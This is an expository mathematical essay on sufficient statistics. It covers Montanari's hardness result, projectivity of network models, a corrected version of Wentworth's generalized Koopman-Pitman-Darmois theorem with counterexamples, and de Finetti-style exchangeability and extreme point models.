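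Montanari (2014), in *Computational Implications of Reducing Data to Sufficient Statistics*, shows that reducing the data can make an easy problem intractable. His model has p sites, each with k neighbours and a value of 0 or 1. The interactions are known and favour disagreement. Each pair of neighbours with different values multiplies the probability by e^(2β). Each site also has an unknown field θᵢ. We observe many independent snapshots of the whole system, and the average values at the sites are together sufficient for the fields.

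We can estimate θᵢ from the full snapshots by selecting those in which all k neighbours of site i are 0. In these, the odds that the site is 1 are exp(2βk + θᵢ). With three neighbours and β = 0.6, if the site is 1 nine times as often as it is 0, the estimate is log 9 − 3.6 ≈ −1.4. The computing time is proportional to the number of sites and the number of snapshots. If the fields are bounded, the number of snapshots needed for a given accuracy grows only as the logarithm of the number of sites.

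This method fails once we reduce the data to the site averages, because they do not show how often the neighbours were all 0. Montanari proves that no other fast method can replace it in general, since such a method would also give a fast way to approximate the partition function with all fields set to zero. The logarithm of that partition function is the maximum of a concave function F of the site averages. The slope of F at any point is minus the vector of fields that produces those averages. A fast method for finding the fields would therefore give us the slope everywhere, and we could follow it to the maximum. To find the value of F there, we could start at a point where nearly all sites are 0 and F is approximately known, and integrate the slope along a path to the maximum.

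But Allan Sly and Nike Sun had proved in 2012 that no algorithm can approximate this partition function in polynomial time for all such networks if k is at least 3 and β is above a threshold, about 0.55 for k = 3. Their proof assumes that RP ≠ NP, a standard conjecture, which implies that even randomized algorithms cannot quickly solve some problems whose solutions are quick to check. The result is about the worst case in large networks with strong interactions. Below the threshold, fast algorithms can approximate the partition function.

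This is consistent with the theory of sufficiency, which is about information rather than computing time. Given only the number of heads, we can generate a new set of coin flips that is as informative about the coin as the original. Similarly, we could in principle draw random snapshots with the observed site averages and apply the easy method to them, but for these spin models, drawing such snapshots can itself be intractable.

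### Extending a model to a larger network

Montanari's estimator uses many snapshots of the whole system, but sociologists who study friendships often have a single snapshot of part of a network. They commonly use exponential random graph models, in which the ties between people are the random variables and the sufficient statistics are counts of small patterns such as ties and triangles. They fit the model to the observed part and interpret the parameters as properties of the whole network.

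Shalizi and Rinaldo (2011), in *Consistency under sampling of exponential random graph models*, ask when this is valid. Summing the whole-network model's probabilities over everything unobserved should give the model for the observed part, with the same parameters. They call a family with this property projective.

The number of triangles fails this test with just three people. Suppose each triangle multiplies a network's weight (its unnormalized probability) by 5, and the model has no other statistics. Of the eight possible networks, one has weight 5 and seven have weight 1, for a total of 12. Anna and Ben are friends in four of them, with a total weight of 8, so the probability of their friendship is 2/3. If we apply the same model to Anna and Ben alone, no triangle is possible and the probability is 1/2.

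Shalizi and Rinaldo prove that an exponential family on discrete data is projective if and only if its statistics have "separable increments". This means that when we add new variables, the possible changes in the statistics, and the number of ways to produce each change, do not depend on the values of the old variables. (They assume that the density has no separate factor h(x).) If δ is the change in the statistics, summing the larger model over the new variables multiplies each old configuration's original weight by the sum of exp(θ·δ) over all values of the new variables. The smaller model is recovered only if this sum is the same for every old configuration. If that holds for all θ, each change must occur equally often for every old configuration.

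Counts of ties pass the test, because a new person can form ties in the same number of ways whatever ties already exist. So does any model in which ties between different pairs of people are independent. Such models are not realistic, since two people with a friend in common are unusually likely to be friends. But any statistic that counts triangles or larger patterns fails, because the number of triangles a newcomer can complete depends on the existing ties.

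Shalizi and Rinaldo also apply their theorem to a row of Ising spins without a field. A new spin at the end either agrees or disagrees with the last one, so the sum of products of neighboring spins changes by +1 or −1, and each change can happen in exactly one way. The row is therefore projective, although its spins all depend on each other. With a field, the row is not projective, because the joint change in the sum of the spins and the sum of the products depends on the last spin.

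The square grid fails even without a field. A spin that completes a square has two neighbours already in the grid. If they agree, the sum of products changes by +2 or −2, and if they disagree, it does not change. For J = 0.5, two neighbouring spins agree with probability 0.73 on their own and 0.77 in a square of four. Shalizi and Rinaldo attribute the failure of network models to statistics that let every variable interact with every other, so that no boundary separates one part from the rest. This explains the failure for triangles well, but the grid shows that purely local interactions can fail too.

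For networks, they recommend treating the unobserved part as missing data, or modelling how ties change over time given the existing network. The grid has a simpler solution because its interactions are local. If we observe a 5 × 5 window of a larger grid, we can treat the outer ring of spins as given and model only the inner nine. Given the ring, the distribution of the inner spins depends on the same h and J as the whole grid, however large the grid is.

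## The generalized theorem for sparse causal networks

The Hammersley–Clifford theorem derives local factors from a graph alone. The main theorem of *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* assumes a short summary as well as a graph, and describes how the factors depend on the parameter.

Suppose we record the temperature of a cellar every hour, in degrees above its long-run average. A fraction a of each hour's excess remains in the next hour, and the weather adds a normal disturbance with variance 1, so that xₜ = a·xₜ₋₁ + noise. The readings form a Markov chain, which is a Bayesian network with the arrows x₁ → x₂ → x₃ and so on. If the readings are 4, 2, 3 and 1, and the first does not depend on a, the log-likelihood is, apart from a constant,

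(4·2 + 2·3 + 3·1)·a − ½(4² + 2² + 3²)·a² = 17a − 14.5a².

The readings are dependent, but two sums are sufficient, even after a thousand hours. Now suppose somebody opens the door in hour 50 and the disturbance in that hour is Cauchy. Its term in the log-likelihood, −log(1 + (x₅₀ − a·x₄₉)²), cannot be computed from the two sums. We have to keep x₄₉ and x₅₀ separately, so the summary has four components.

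### The statement

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be continuous variables that form a Bayesian network for every value of θ. Write pa(i) for the parents of variable i. According to the theorem, a D-dimensional sufficient statistic exists only if the joint density has the form

(1/Z(θ)) · exp( U(θ)·Σ gᵢ(xᵢ, x_pa(i)) ) · ∏ P(xᵢ | x_pa(i); θ₀) · ∏ P(xⱼ | x_pa(j); θ).

The sum and the first product run over the ordinary variables i, and the last product runs over the exception variables j. As in the theorem for independent readings, D is the number of components in the assumed summary, θ₀ is the reference value, and Z(θ) normalizes the density. U(θ) again contains at most D functions, shared by all the ordinary variables. But each gᵢ can now also depend on the parents of variable i, and there can be more exceptions. The proof again chooses a set B of at most D variables. The set E of exceptions contains the variables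 in B and in their Markov blankets, along with the children of the variables in those blankets.

For the cellar with its door closed, we take a = 0 as the reference value, which gives U(a) = (a, −a²/2) and gₜ = (xₜxₜ₋₁, xₜ₋₁²), with no exceptions. In a network without arrows, all blankets are empty, so E is the same as B and we recover the theorem for independent readings.

### Freezing the neighbours

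The proof again starts from the Additive Summary Equation and differentiates the log-likelihood ratio with respect to each variable. This gives n columns, of which at most D are linearly independent at any sample.

With independent readings, each column depended only on its own reading. Now xⱼ appears in its own factor and in the factors of its children, so its column depends on its whole Markov blanket. In the cellar, the column for the second hour is

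a·(x₁ + x₃) − a²·x₂,

which is 7a − 2a² for the readings above. If the third reading changes, this column changes too.

We therefore have to hold more variables fixed. Let x⁰ be a sample at which the rank is maximal, and let B be a set of variables whose columns form a basis there. Let N(B) be B together with the blankets of its members. If we fix every variable in N(B) at its value in x⁰, the columns of B stay the same whatever values the other variables take. Every other column must then stay in the span S of B's columns, since otherwise the rank would exceed its maximum.

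We go from x⁰ to an arbitrary sample x in two stages. First we move the variables outside N(B) and hold the rest fixed. Every column we integrate lies in S, so the total change in the log-likelihood ratio also lies in S. Then we move the variables in N(B). This changes only the factors that involve a variable in N(B), so the exceptions are the factors of those variables and of their children.

### A drifting drone

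At this point Wentworth concludes that the ordinary factors contribute only through U(θ). This does not follow, and the theorem as stated is false. The first stage shows that the total change lies in S, but the total includes the exceptional factors. These can share variables with ordinary factors, so the ordinary and exceptional contributions can have parts outside S that cancel.

Here is a case where they do. A drone starts at position 0 and drifts at an unknown speed of θ metres per second. A fair coin decides at the start whether it drifts east or west. Gusts add an independent normal error with variance 1 to each second's movement. We record the positions x₁, …, xₙ but do not know the direction. Averaging over the two directions gives the density

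φ(x₁)·φ(x₂ − x₁)⋯φ(xₙ − xₙ₋₁) · e^(−nθ²/2) · cosh(θxₙ),

where φ is the standard normal density and cosh(u) = (e^u + e^(−u))/2. The last position is sufficient for θ, so D = 1 for a flight of any length.

The positions also form a Markov chain. After any number of seconds, the odds of east against west are e^(2θx), where x is the current position, so earlier positions add nothing to a forecast. The density of the next position x′ is

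P(x′ | x; θ) = φ(x′ − x) · e^(−θ²/2) · cosh(θx′)/cosh(θx).

This density is smooth and positive everywhere, but it does not have the exponential form. The derivative of log cosh(θx) is θ·tanh(θx), which becomes infinite at x = iπ/(2θ). In any finite collection of speeds, the function for the highest speed becomes infinite at a point where the others are finite. The rank is therefore infinite, as it was for the Cauchy family.

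For a flight of 1,000 seconds, B can contain only the last position, because all the other columns are zero. The exceptions are then the factors of the last two positions. But the product of the other 998 factors contains cosh(θx₉₉₈), so these factors do not have the form the theorem claims. The next factor contains 1/cosh(θx₉₉₈), which cancels this term, and that is why the column for x₉₉₈ is zero. Adding more exceptions does not help, because any set of factors left as ordinary has an uncancelled cosh at its edge.

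The proof does establish a slightly weaker result. The total change in the first stage equals its own projection onto S, and we can split this projection into one term per factor. Together with the second stage, this gives

log P(x; θ) − log P(x; θ₀) = C(θ) + U(θ)·Σ gᵢ(xᵢ, x_pa(i)) + Σ hⱼ(xⱼ, x_pa(j); θ).

The first sum runs over the ordinary variables and the second over the exceptions, and each hⱼ can depend on θ in any way. So the joint density is still a product with one factor for each variable and its parents, and all but the exceptional factors have the exponential form. But these factors need not be the conditional densities of the network. For the drone, we can put cosh(θxₙ) into the last factor and leave θ out of the others.

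The theorem for independent readings does not have this problem, because there no two factors share a variable.

In the corrected version, most factors either do not depend on the parameter θ or depend on it through the same D directions. A factor that does not depend on θ satisfies the exponential form trivially, with gᵢ = 0, and can have any shape. Suppose x₁ equals θ plus Cauchy noise, and each of 999 further variables equals the previous one plus Cauchy noise. Then x₁ is sufficient, and 999 of the 1,000 factors count as exponential in form although they are all Cauchy densities. The theorem concerns how the data and the parameter interact, and it does not imply that the variables have normal or other familiar distributions.

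It also does not describe the mechanisms that produce the data, if we treat each conditional density as a mechanism. All 1,000 of the drone's movements follow a law that is not exponential in form, yet one number summarizes the record.

### Counting exceptions

If B contains hour 10 of the cellar record, the proof freezes hours 9, 10 and 11. Each hour's factor involves that hour and the one before, so the factors of hours 9, 10, 11 and 12 involve a frozen variable. Each chosen variable in a Markov chain therefore produces four exceptions, or fewer if it is near an end of the chain or if two neighbourhoods overlap.

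*Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* states that if no Markov blanket has more than k variables, there are fewer than k²D exceptions. A chain has k = 2, so the bound would be fewer than four exceptions for each chosen variable, but the actual number is four. The number can even exceed k². Suppose a signal enters a cable in the middle and travels outwards in both directions, so that the network consists of two chains with a common root. All blankets still have at most two members, but if B contains the root, there are five exceptions, namely the root, its two children and its two grandchildren.

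The correct bound is (k² + 1)D. A chosen variable has at most k others in its blanket, and each of those has at most k − 1 further children, so the total is at most 1 + k + k(k − 1) = k² + 1. The difference is too small to affect any use of the theorem.

For larger blankets, both bounds tend to be loose. Wentworth's circuit of NAND gates has k = 6, which gives 36D. We can count the exceptions directly when a gate and all the gates around it each have two inputs and feed two others. The gate and its blanket make seven. Each of its two inputs feeds one more gate, each of its two children feeds two more, and each of the children's other inputs feeds one more. That adds eight, for a total of 15.

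| Network | Largest blanket k | k² | Exceptions per chosen variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chain | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Two chains with a common root, root chosen | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Circuit of NAND gates | 6 | 36 | at most 15 |
| Hub that feeds all other variables | n − 1 | (n − 1)² | all n |

In a circuit with a million gates and a summary of ten numbers, at most 150 factors would be exceptions. In a small network, every factor may be an exception. For example, the greenhouse network has five variables, and all five factors are exceptions if B contains the indoor temperature. Even in a large network, these counts are upper limits. The cellar record with the open door has D = 4, which allows 16 exceptions, but only the factor of hour 50 lacks the exponential form.

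A hub, meaning a variable that touches most of the network, is a bigger problem for the theorem than a small network is. Wentworth warns that a hub's neighbourhood could contain most of the variables. Choosing any variable that depends directly on the hub has the same effect, because the hub is in that variable's Markov blanket. The proof therefore holds the hub fixed, and every factor that involves it becomes an exception.

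This is a real failure and not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose a supply voltage V feeds a thousand sensors, which have independent normal errors with variance 1 and the common mean e^(θV). We observe V, whose distribution does not depend on θ. The log-likelihood is, apart from a constant,

e^(θV)·Σxᵢ − 500·e^(2θV),

so V and the sum of the readings are sufficient, and D = 2. But the function of θ that multiplies each reading changes with V, and no finite list U(θ) covers it for every voltage. All thousand sensors are therefore exceptions.

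We can avoid this problem by treating the hub as given. At a fixed voltage v, the sensors are independent and e^(θv) is a single function of θ, so the sensors all have the exponential form. In general, fixing the hub leaves a sparser network for which the original summary is still sufficient. We can apply the theorem to this network, but B, U and the functions gᵢ may depend on the hub's value.

### Markov random fields and regularity

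Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, in *Natural Abstractions* (2023), restated the theorem in a form that also covers undirected graphs. They assume the joint density is a product of positive potentials ψᵢ, each depending on θ and some set of variables. For a Bayesian network, the potentials are the conditional densities, and each set consists of a variable and its parents. For a Markov random field, the sets are the maximal cliques, by the Hammersley–Clifford theorem. Wentworth had not written down the undirected case, but they say it follows easily from his method.

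Suppose we measure the temperature of a metal plate at the sites of a 100 × 100 grid, and each temperature is independent of the rest given its four neighbours. The cliques are the 19,800 neighbouring pairs. If B contains an interior site, the proof freezes that site and its four neighbours. The site belongs to four pairs, and each neighbour belongs to three others, so 16 potentials are exceptions. With a three-component summary, at most 48 of the 19,800 potentials could be exceptions.

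Jenner and colleagues observe that the exceptions are few if D is small compared with n and each potential involves only a few variables. Each variable must also appear in only a few potentials. In the supply voltage example, every factor involves at most two variables, but all of them involve V.

Lang wrote a formal proof in a separate PDF. The three describe the theorem as carefully formalized except for some regularity conditions that remain to be clarified. The drone example poses a different problem, since its densities satisfy any regularity condition we could reasonably ask for. Their statement keeps the original potentials for the exceptions, so it fails for the drone if we use the conditional densities as potentials. This is easy to fix for Markov random fields, because we can move a function of a shared variable from one potential to another without changing the joint density. The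 theorem then holds for some choice of potentials on the same sets of variables, though not for every choice.

As before, the proof requires differentiable densities whose support does not depend on θ. It also requires positive density at the mixed samples on the two-stage route from x⁰ to x, which take some of their values from x⁰ and the others from x. This can fail even when the support is the same for every θ. For example, if the temperature of the cellar could never change by more than one degree in an hour, we could not hold hour 10 at 4 degrees while moving hour 9 to 9 degrees.

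NAND gates also violate these conditions. Their values are 0 and 1, so there is nothing to differentiate. A gate's inputs also determine its output, so we cannot change one while holding the other fixed. The figure of 36D illustrates how the wiring limits the number of exceptions. To apply the theorem to a circuit, we would have to model its voltages as continuous and noisy.

### What the theorem takes for granted

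The theorem assumes, but does not show, that a short summary exists. Sparsity alone does not guarantee one, as the Ising grid with separate parameters showed. The cellar record would also have no summary much shorter than itself if every hour had its own unknown coefficient. Wentworth argues that sparse networks are found throughout the physical sciences, so exponential forms should be common wherever short summaries exist. The application to natural abstractions therefore depends on the existence of short summaries, which has to be checked case by case.

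The length of a summary also depends on which parameters we want to estimate. The sums 17 and 29 contain all the information about a in the four readings, but they do not determine the current temperature, which we need to forecast the next hour. If the variance of the disturbances is also unknown, we need a third sum, 2² + 3² + 1² = 14. For the same data, D can therefore range from zero, if nothing is unknown, to the length of the record.

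Low rank does not guarantee a short summary either, as the map of the plane onto a Y showed, and two linked variables are enough for the same thing to happen in a network. Let y(x₁, x₂) be that map, and let θ have two components. Consider the density proportional to

φ(x₁)·φ(x₂) · exp( θ·y(x₁, x₂) ).

It is smooth and positive everywhere, and we can write it as a network with the single arrow x₁ → x₂. One number is sufficient near any sample around which the rank is constant, but no continuous one-component summary is sufficient for all samples. We can therefore learn at most how far data close to the observed data could be compressed by measuring the rank there.

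### Symmetry

For identically distributed readings, Wentworth removed the exceptions by swapping them with ordinary variables. He expected the same technique to work for Markov chains whose law does not change over time, and more generally for causal models defined by recursion, where each call repeats the same piece of the network. *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* proves only the case of independent readings.

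In the drone's chain, every step has the same transition density, so the symmetry is as strong as a chain allows. Yet none of the steps has the exponential form. To see what symmetry does achieve, consider a long chain of this type with a summary of D components. Two consecutive ordinary steps, from x to x′ and from x′ to x″, share only the variable x′. Any parts of their log-likelihood ratios that lie outside S must cancel as x′ varies. Since both steps use the same function, this is possible only if the ratio for a single step is

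U(θ)·g(x, x′) + A(x′; θ) − A(x; θ) + c(θ).

When we add up the steps, the terms in A cancel except at the two ends of the chain. Symmetry therefore removes the exceptions from the interior, but the first and last variables can still depend on θ in any way. A is log cosh(θx) for the drone and zero for the cellar.

A symmetry is useful only if it maps an exceptional factor to the position of an ordinary one. We can exchange the thousand sensors in any way without changing their joint distribution, but this gives no new information because they are all exceptions.

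### Summaries that grow

The theorem applies to each value of n separately, so it also covers summaries whose dimension grows like log n, as in Wentworth's example of measuring a car. Wentworth did not think the logarithm was special and expected similar results for any growth slower than n.

For example, somebody might open the cellar door in hours 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Each opening produces one Cauchy disturbance, so we must keep two readings for it. In 1,000 hours there are nine openings, so the two sums and 18 readings are sufficient, and the summary has 20 components. In a million hours there are 19 openings, and the summary has 40 components. The theorem allows four exceptions per component, which is 80 among the first 1,000 factors (8 per cent) and 160 among the first million (0.016 per cent).

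The result is weaker when the summary grows faster with n, but it can still limit the number of exceptions. If the summary of a chain has √n components, the theorem allows about 13 per cent of the factors to be exceptions at n = 1,000 and 0.4 per cent at n = 1,000,000. If the summary grows in proportion to n, the share of exceptions need not shrink, and in a chain the theorem allows every factor to be an exception once the summary is a quarter as long as the data.

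Wentworth also wrote that once the summary is smaller than the data, the distribution of the n data points must be an exponential family. This is right for independent, identically distributed readings, but in a network it applies only to the ordinary factors. Under the theorem, the choices of B and U can also change with the sample size. The share of exceptions can therefore shrink towards zero while their number grows without limit, as it does when the cellar door keeps opening.

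## Coin flips and exchangeable sequences

The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem assumes that the data are independent given a parameter, and shows what form their distribution must take if a short summary exists. Bruno de Finetti instead began with a judgement about which summary matters, and derived the parameter and the independence from it.

Take the ten flips H H T H H H T H T H again, but do not assume that the coin has a fixed bias or that the flips are independent. Suppose we judge only that their order is irrelevant, so that any two sequences of the same length with the same number of heads are equally probable. Statisticians call such flips exchangeable. De Finetti proved in 1931 that if an infinite sequence of flips is exchangeable, there is exactly one probability distribution μ on the interval from 0 to 1 such that

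P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θ^t (1−θ)^(n−t) μ(dθ)

for every n, where t is the number of heads. The flips behave as if somebody had drawn a bias θ from μ and then flipped a coin with that bias independently. The share of heads converges to θ, so the parameter is a long-run frequency, and μ plays the part of a prior.

If μ is flat, each sequence of ten flips with seven heads has probability 1/1320, and the flip after it lands heads with probability 2/3. The flips are independent only if we know θ. If we don't, the first flip lands heads with probability 1/2, but the second lands heads with probability 2/3 if the first did.

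In *Extreme Point Models in Statistics*, Lauritzen (1984) restates exchangeability in terms of a statistic. Flips are exchangeable exactly when all arrangements are equally probable given the number of heads. So the number of heads is sufficient for the family of all exchangeable distributions, not just for independent flips.

### Finite sequences

De Finetti's theorem requires an exchangeable sequence that could continue forever. Suppose an urn contains one red and one white ball, and we draw both, one after the other. The two possible orders each have probability 1/2, so the draws are exchangeable, but they are not a mixture of independent draws. In such a mixture, the probability of two reds would be the average of θ², where θ is the probability of red. Two reds never occur, so θ would always have to be 0. But two whites never occur either, so θ would also always have to be 1, which is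 a contradiction.

We can still write the urn as a mixture if we allow negative weights. We give a fair coin weight 2, and give weight −1/2 each to a coin that always lands heads and a coin that always lands tails. Two heads then have probability 2·¼ − ½ = 0, and so do two tails, while heads-tails and tails-heads each have probability 2·¼ = ½. *Finite Exchangeability, Ergodic Decomposition and Exponential Families* (Velkey and Orbanz, 2025) proves that every finite exchangeable sequence of bits has a representation of this kind. The weights are no longer probabilities, so we cannot interpret them as beliefs about an unknown bias.

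Draws without replacement are closer to independent when the urn is larger. If half of the n balls are red, the first two draws differ in colour with probability n/(2(n−1)), which is 1 for two balls, 2/3 for four and about 0.505 for a hundred. Every exchangeable sequence of n flips is a mixture of urns with n balls, because given the number of heads, the flips are draws without replacement. If we look at only a few draws from a large urn, putting the balls back barely changes the probabilities.

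Persi Diaconis and David Freedman turned this comparison into a bound in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980). For the first k of n exchangeable variables with c possible values, the variation distance between their distribution and the nearest mixture of independent, identically distributed variables is at most 2ck/n. For the first 10 of 10,000 coin flips, the bound is 0.004, so no event involving those ten flips has a probability more than 0.004 away from its value under the mixture. With infinitely many possible values, the bound is k(k−1)/n, or 0.009 for the same k and n. Diaconis and Freedman give examples in which the error shrinks at these rates and no faster. For the two-ball urn, the bound is 4, which is too large to be informative.

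### Markov chains

Exchangeability is the wrong judgement if each flip may depend on the one before. In *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains* (1980), Diaconis and Freedman replace it with partial exchangeability, which requires equal probabilities only for strings that have the same first state and the same number of transitions of each type.

The ten flips above start with heads and contain three transitions from heads to heads, three from heads to tails, three from tails to heads and none from tails to tails. Any string with the same start and the same transitions must have four runs of heads separated by single tails. There are 20 ways to divide seven heads into four runs, so 20 of the 120 arrangements share this start and these transitions. One of them is H H H H T H T H T H. Seven heads followed by three tails is the only string that starts with heads and has six transitions from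 heads to heads, one from heads to tails and two from tails to tails.

If heads follows heads with probability a and follows tails with probability b, the nine transitions in the original string have probability a³(1−a)³b³. The first state and the transition counts are therefore sufficient for a Markov chain. Diaconis and Freedman prove that a recurrent process, meaning one that keeps returning to its starting state, is a mixture of Markov chains if and only if it is partially exchangeable.

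Without recurrence, a partially exchangeable sequence need not be a mixture of Markov chains. Suppose a machine works for exactly three days and then stays broken forever. No other string has the same starting state and transition counts as its record, so the sequence is automatically partially exchangeable. But in a Markov chain, the chance of breaking down is the same after every working day, so no chain or mixture of chains can make a breakdown on the fourth day certain.

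The Markov case also has a finite version. *A Finite Form of De Finetti's Theorem for Stationary Markov Exchangeability* (Zaman, 1986) shows that k consecutive elements of a longer sequence are nearly a mixture of Markov chains if the longer sequence is both stationary and partially exchangeable.

### From statistics to models

Freedman had already generalized de Finetti's theorem in 1962, and others, including Per Martin-Löf, Lauritzen and Diaconis, helped to develop a general method. For each sample size, we choose a statistic and a distribution of the data given that statistic. These choices must be consistent, meaning that once we know the statistic of a short sample, the statistic of a longer one must give no further information about how the short sample is arranged. We then collect all distributions of the infinite sequence that satisfy these conditions.

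A mixture of two such distributions also satisfies the conditions, so the collection is convex. Its extreme points are the distributions that are not mixtures of other members. Lauritzen shows that every member is a mixture of extreme points in exactly one way. The extreme points make up the statistical model, and the parameter labels them. They are also the only members we could identify from a single infinite sequence of data. For exchangeable coin flips, the extreme points are the distributions of independent flips with a fixed bias.

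The laboratory that weighed a metal block could have obtained its normal model this way. Suppose it keeps only the sum and the sum of squares, and judges that, given these, the readings are uniformly distributed over the sphere of samples that share them. If it makes the same judgement for every number of readings, the extreme points are independent normal readings with a fixed mean and variance, including the case of zero variance. The laboratory then decides to treat 3, 5, 4, 8, 5 and 3, 4, 4, 7, 7 as equivalent before it arrives at the normal distribution.

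*Partial Exchangeability for Contingency Tables* (Diaconis, 2022) applies the method to tables of counts. Suppose we record hair colour and blood group for an unlimited series of exchangeable people, and judge that swapping the blood groups of any two people would not change the probability of the record. Then the people behave like independent draws from a population in which hair colour and blood group are independent, with unknown frequencies of each. The totals for each hair colour and each blood group are sufficient.

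### When the extreme models are exponential

The extreme points form an exponential family if the statistic is a sum over the observations and the distribution given that sum has a suitable form. In the simplest case, the outcomes are discrete, the statistic is t(x₁) + … + t(xₙ), and all samples with the same sum are equally likely. Reordering a sample does not change the sum, so the sequence is exchangeable. De Finetti's theorem extends to general outcomes, so under each extreme point the observations are independent draws from some distribution p(x).

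For a single observation, p(x) can depend only on t(x). For two, p(x)p(y) can depend only on t(x) + t(y). If we write g(t) for the logarithm of p, then

g(s) + g(t) = h(s + t)

for some function h. This is a version of Cauchy's functional equation, and apart from pathological cases its solutions are straight lines. So log p(x) = λt(x) − A(λ), which is the exponential form. If samples with the same sum have probabilities proportional to a product a(x₁)⋯a(xₙ), the same argument gives a(x)·exp(λt(x) − A(λ)). Diaconis and Freedman's *Cauchy's Equation and de Finetti's Theorem* takes its title from this connection. With continuous data, the equation has to hold only almost everywhere, the case that Denny studied in 1970.

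Here we derive independence from the assumption that the statistic is a sum, reversing the direction of the classical theorem. We do not need to limit the dimension of the statistic, but we must specify the distribution of the data given the statistic at every sample size, which the classical theorem does not require.

Lauritzen also allows operations other than addition. Suppose the observations are positive whole numbers, and all samples with the same maximum are equally probable. Up to a constant, p(x) is then a function φ(x) with

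φ(s)·φ(t) = φ(max(s, t)).

Setting s = t gives φ(t)² = φ(t), so φ can only be 0 or 1. If φ(t) = 1, then φ is also 1 for every smaller number. The extreme points are therefore the uniform distributions on 1, 2, …, θ. This is the model for serial numbers. The classical theorem does not cover it because its support depends on θ, but it is an exponential family in Lauritzen's generalized sense.

A model can also be exponential at every sample size without consisting of extreme points. Suppose the flips are independent and flip n has odds of e^θ/2ⁿ of landing heads. For every n, the first n flips form an exponential family, and the number of heads is sufficient. But the odds fall so quickly that only finitely many heads ever occur, and no amount of data determines θ. Each distribution in the model is a mixture of simpler distributions, one for each total number of heads. For independent flips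 with odds πₙe^θ, Lauritzen's general condition for extreme points is that the sum of πₙ/(1+πₙ)² is infinite.

The drifting drone, which refuted the generalized theorem as Wentworth stated it, is another mixture. Given its last position, the distribution of its earlier positions is the same for every drift. The extreme points are drones with a known direction, and their steps have the density

φ(x′ − x) · exp( θ(x′ − x) − θ²/2 ),

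where φ is again the standard normal density and θ is negative for a drift to the west. These steps do have the exponential form. The terms in cosh appeared only because a coin toss mixed the drifts θ and −θ.

For Markov chains with finitely many states and a statistic that is a sum over transitions, Lauritzen expected the non-degenerate extreme points to have a similar structure, but knew of no clear proof at the time. Each transition probability would be an exponential factor times a ratio e(x′)/e(x), and these ratios cancel along the chain except at its ends. Symmetry gave the same form for long chains in the generalized theorem.

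### Inference that ignores order

The forum post *KPD is a weak obstruction* uses symmetry to argue that the classical theorem is less restrictive than it seems. It starts with a program T that summarizes data for judging a proposition A and is sufficient in the Bayesian sense. If T gives the same output for every ordering of the data, conclusions about A don't depend on the order either.

This differs from exchangeability, which concerns the probability of the data, not of A. It also applies only in some cases. In the comments, the post's author gives the example of recognizing a cat in a photograph, where shuffling the pixels destroys the evidence.

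The post's summary is the count and the first m power sums, Σx, Σx², …, Σxᵐ, where m is smaller than the number of data points. For the data 3, 12, 4, 9 and m = 2, the summary is a count of 4, a sum of 28 and a sum of squares of 250. New data 15, 4, 8 have the summary (3, 27, 305), and adding the two gives (7, 55, 555). We can therefore update by addition and discard the old data, just as with a conjugate prior, and the post suggests that this works "apparently without any restrictions on model family".

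But stopping at m power sums is an assumption beyond symmetry. It fails for Cauchy readings, whose likelihood ignores order but differs between 3, 5, 4, 8, 5 and 3, 4, 4, 7, 7, even though these samples have the same sum and the same sum of squares. Their sums of cubes, 853 and 841, distinguish them, but in general n Cauchy readings require all n power sums.

The post's other step, giving up independence given the parameter, does admit models outside the exponential families. Suppose the readings are normal with mean zero, but their common variance is itself random, and its reciprocal has a gamma distribution with shape 3/2 and mean 1/s². For n readings, the density is proportional to

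s⁻ⁿ · [1 + Σx²/(3s²)]^(−(n+3)/2).

The sum of squares is sufficient for s at every sample size, the support is fixed, and the density is smooth. But the family is not exponential in s because the readings are dependent given s, since a large first reading makes a large variance more likely. Wentworth's theorem for sparse networks does not restrict this model either, because every reading depends directly on every other.

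Each distribution in the example is still a mixture of mean-zero normal distributions, which belong to an exponential family. This is typical of sequences that can continue indefinitely. Suppose we fix the distribution of the readings given the first m power sums, consistently for all sample sizes and in the product form used above. The extreme points, which are the models that are not mixtures of others, then have densities of the form a(x)·exp(λ₁x + … + λₘxᵐ − A(λ)). Every other model with the same conditional distributions is a mixture of these. Dropping independence therefore allows mixtures of exponential-family members, but it doesn't allow other components, such as Cauchy distributions.

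### Other entropies

The second half of the post constructs dependent models directly. The ordinary maximum entropy method looks for the distribution closest to a reference distribution q, as measured by relative entropy, among those with given average values of T. The solution is q(D)·exp(λ·T(D)). The post replaces relative entropy with an f-divergence,

D_f(p, q) = Σ p(D) · f( q(D)/p(D) ),

where f is a convex function. Choosing f(u) = −log u gives back relative entropy. Other choices lead to

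p(D) = q(D) · F(λ·T(D)),

where F is an increasing function that depends on f, and T includes a constant so that the probabilities can add up to one. By the factorization theorem, T is sufficient for λ. If neither q nor T depends on the order of the data, the model is exchangeable.

Suppose q makes the observations independent and T is a sum over them. The observations are then independent under p for every λ only if F turns sums into products. This is Cauchy's equation again, so F must be an exponential function.

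The post's example is a sheet of carbon atoms in cells of six. A measurement of the sheet's mass shows that a quarter of the atoms are carbon-12 and the rest carbon-14, so a cell contains 1.5 atoms of carbon-12 on average. The reference distribution treats all 64 arrangements of a cell as equally likely. Three choices of f give these predictions, where the last column follows from the post's formulas:

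| Choice of f | All six carbon-14 | All six carbon-12 | Second atom carbon-12, given that the first is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy | 0.178 | 0.0002 | 0.25 |
| Power law, F(y) = 1/(1 − y) | 0.40 | 0.0040 | 0.41 |
| Bose–Einstein, from a counting argument for bosons | 0.34 | 0.0021 | 0.36 |

All three models agree with the measured mass. Only relative entropy makes the atoms independent.

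The post's construction does not cover all exchangeable distributions, although the post suggests that its two halves together amount to a kind of representation theorem for finite exchangeability. If the number of carbon-12 atoms is the only statistic, the probability of an arrangement can only rise or only fall with that number, because F is increasing. Cells with exactly three atoms of each isotope in random order are exchangeable but do not fit this pattern. A mixture of urns can represent any exchangeable distribution of six atoms.

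The models also change with the sample size. If we apply the power-law recipe with the same share of carbon-12, the probability in the last column is 0.366 for cells of two atoms, 0.377 for three and 0.412 for six. The predicted relation between two atoms therefore depends on how many others we include in the model. In Shalizi and Rinaldo's terms, the family is not projective. This undermines simple updating, because we can still add the sums for old and new data, but the model for the combined data does not imply the model we used for the old data. In the example with a random variance, the models for different sample sizes are consistent with each other, but only because the exponent (n+3)/2 grows with the sample, so no single f gives that density for every n.

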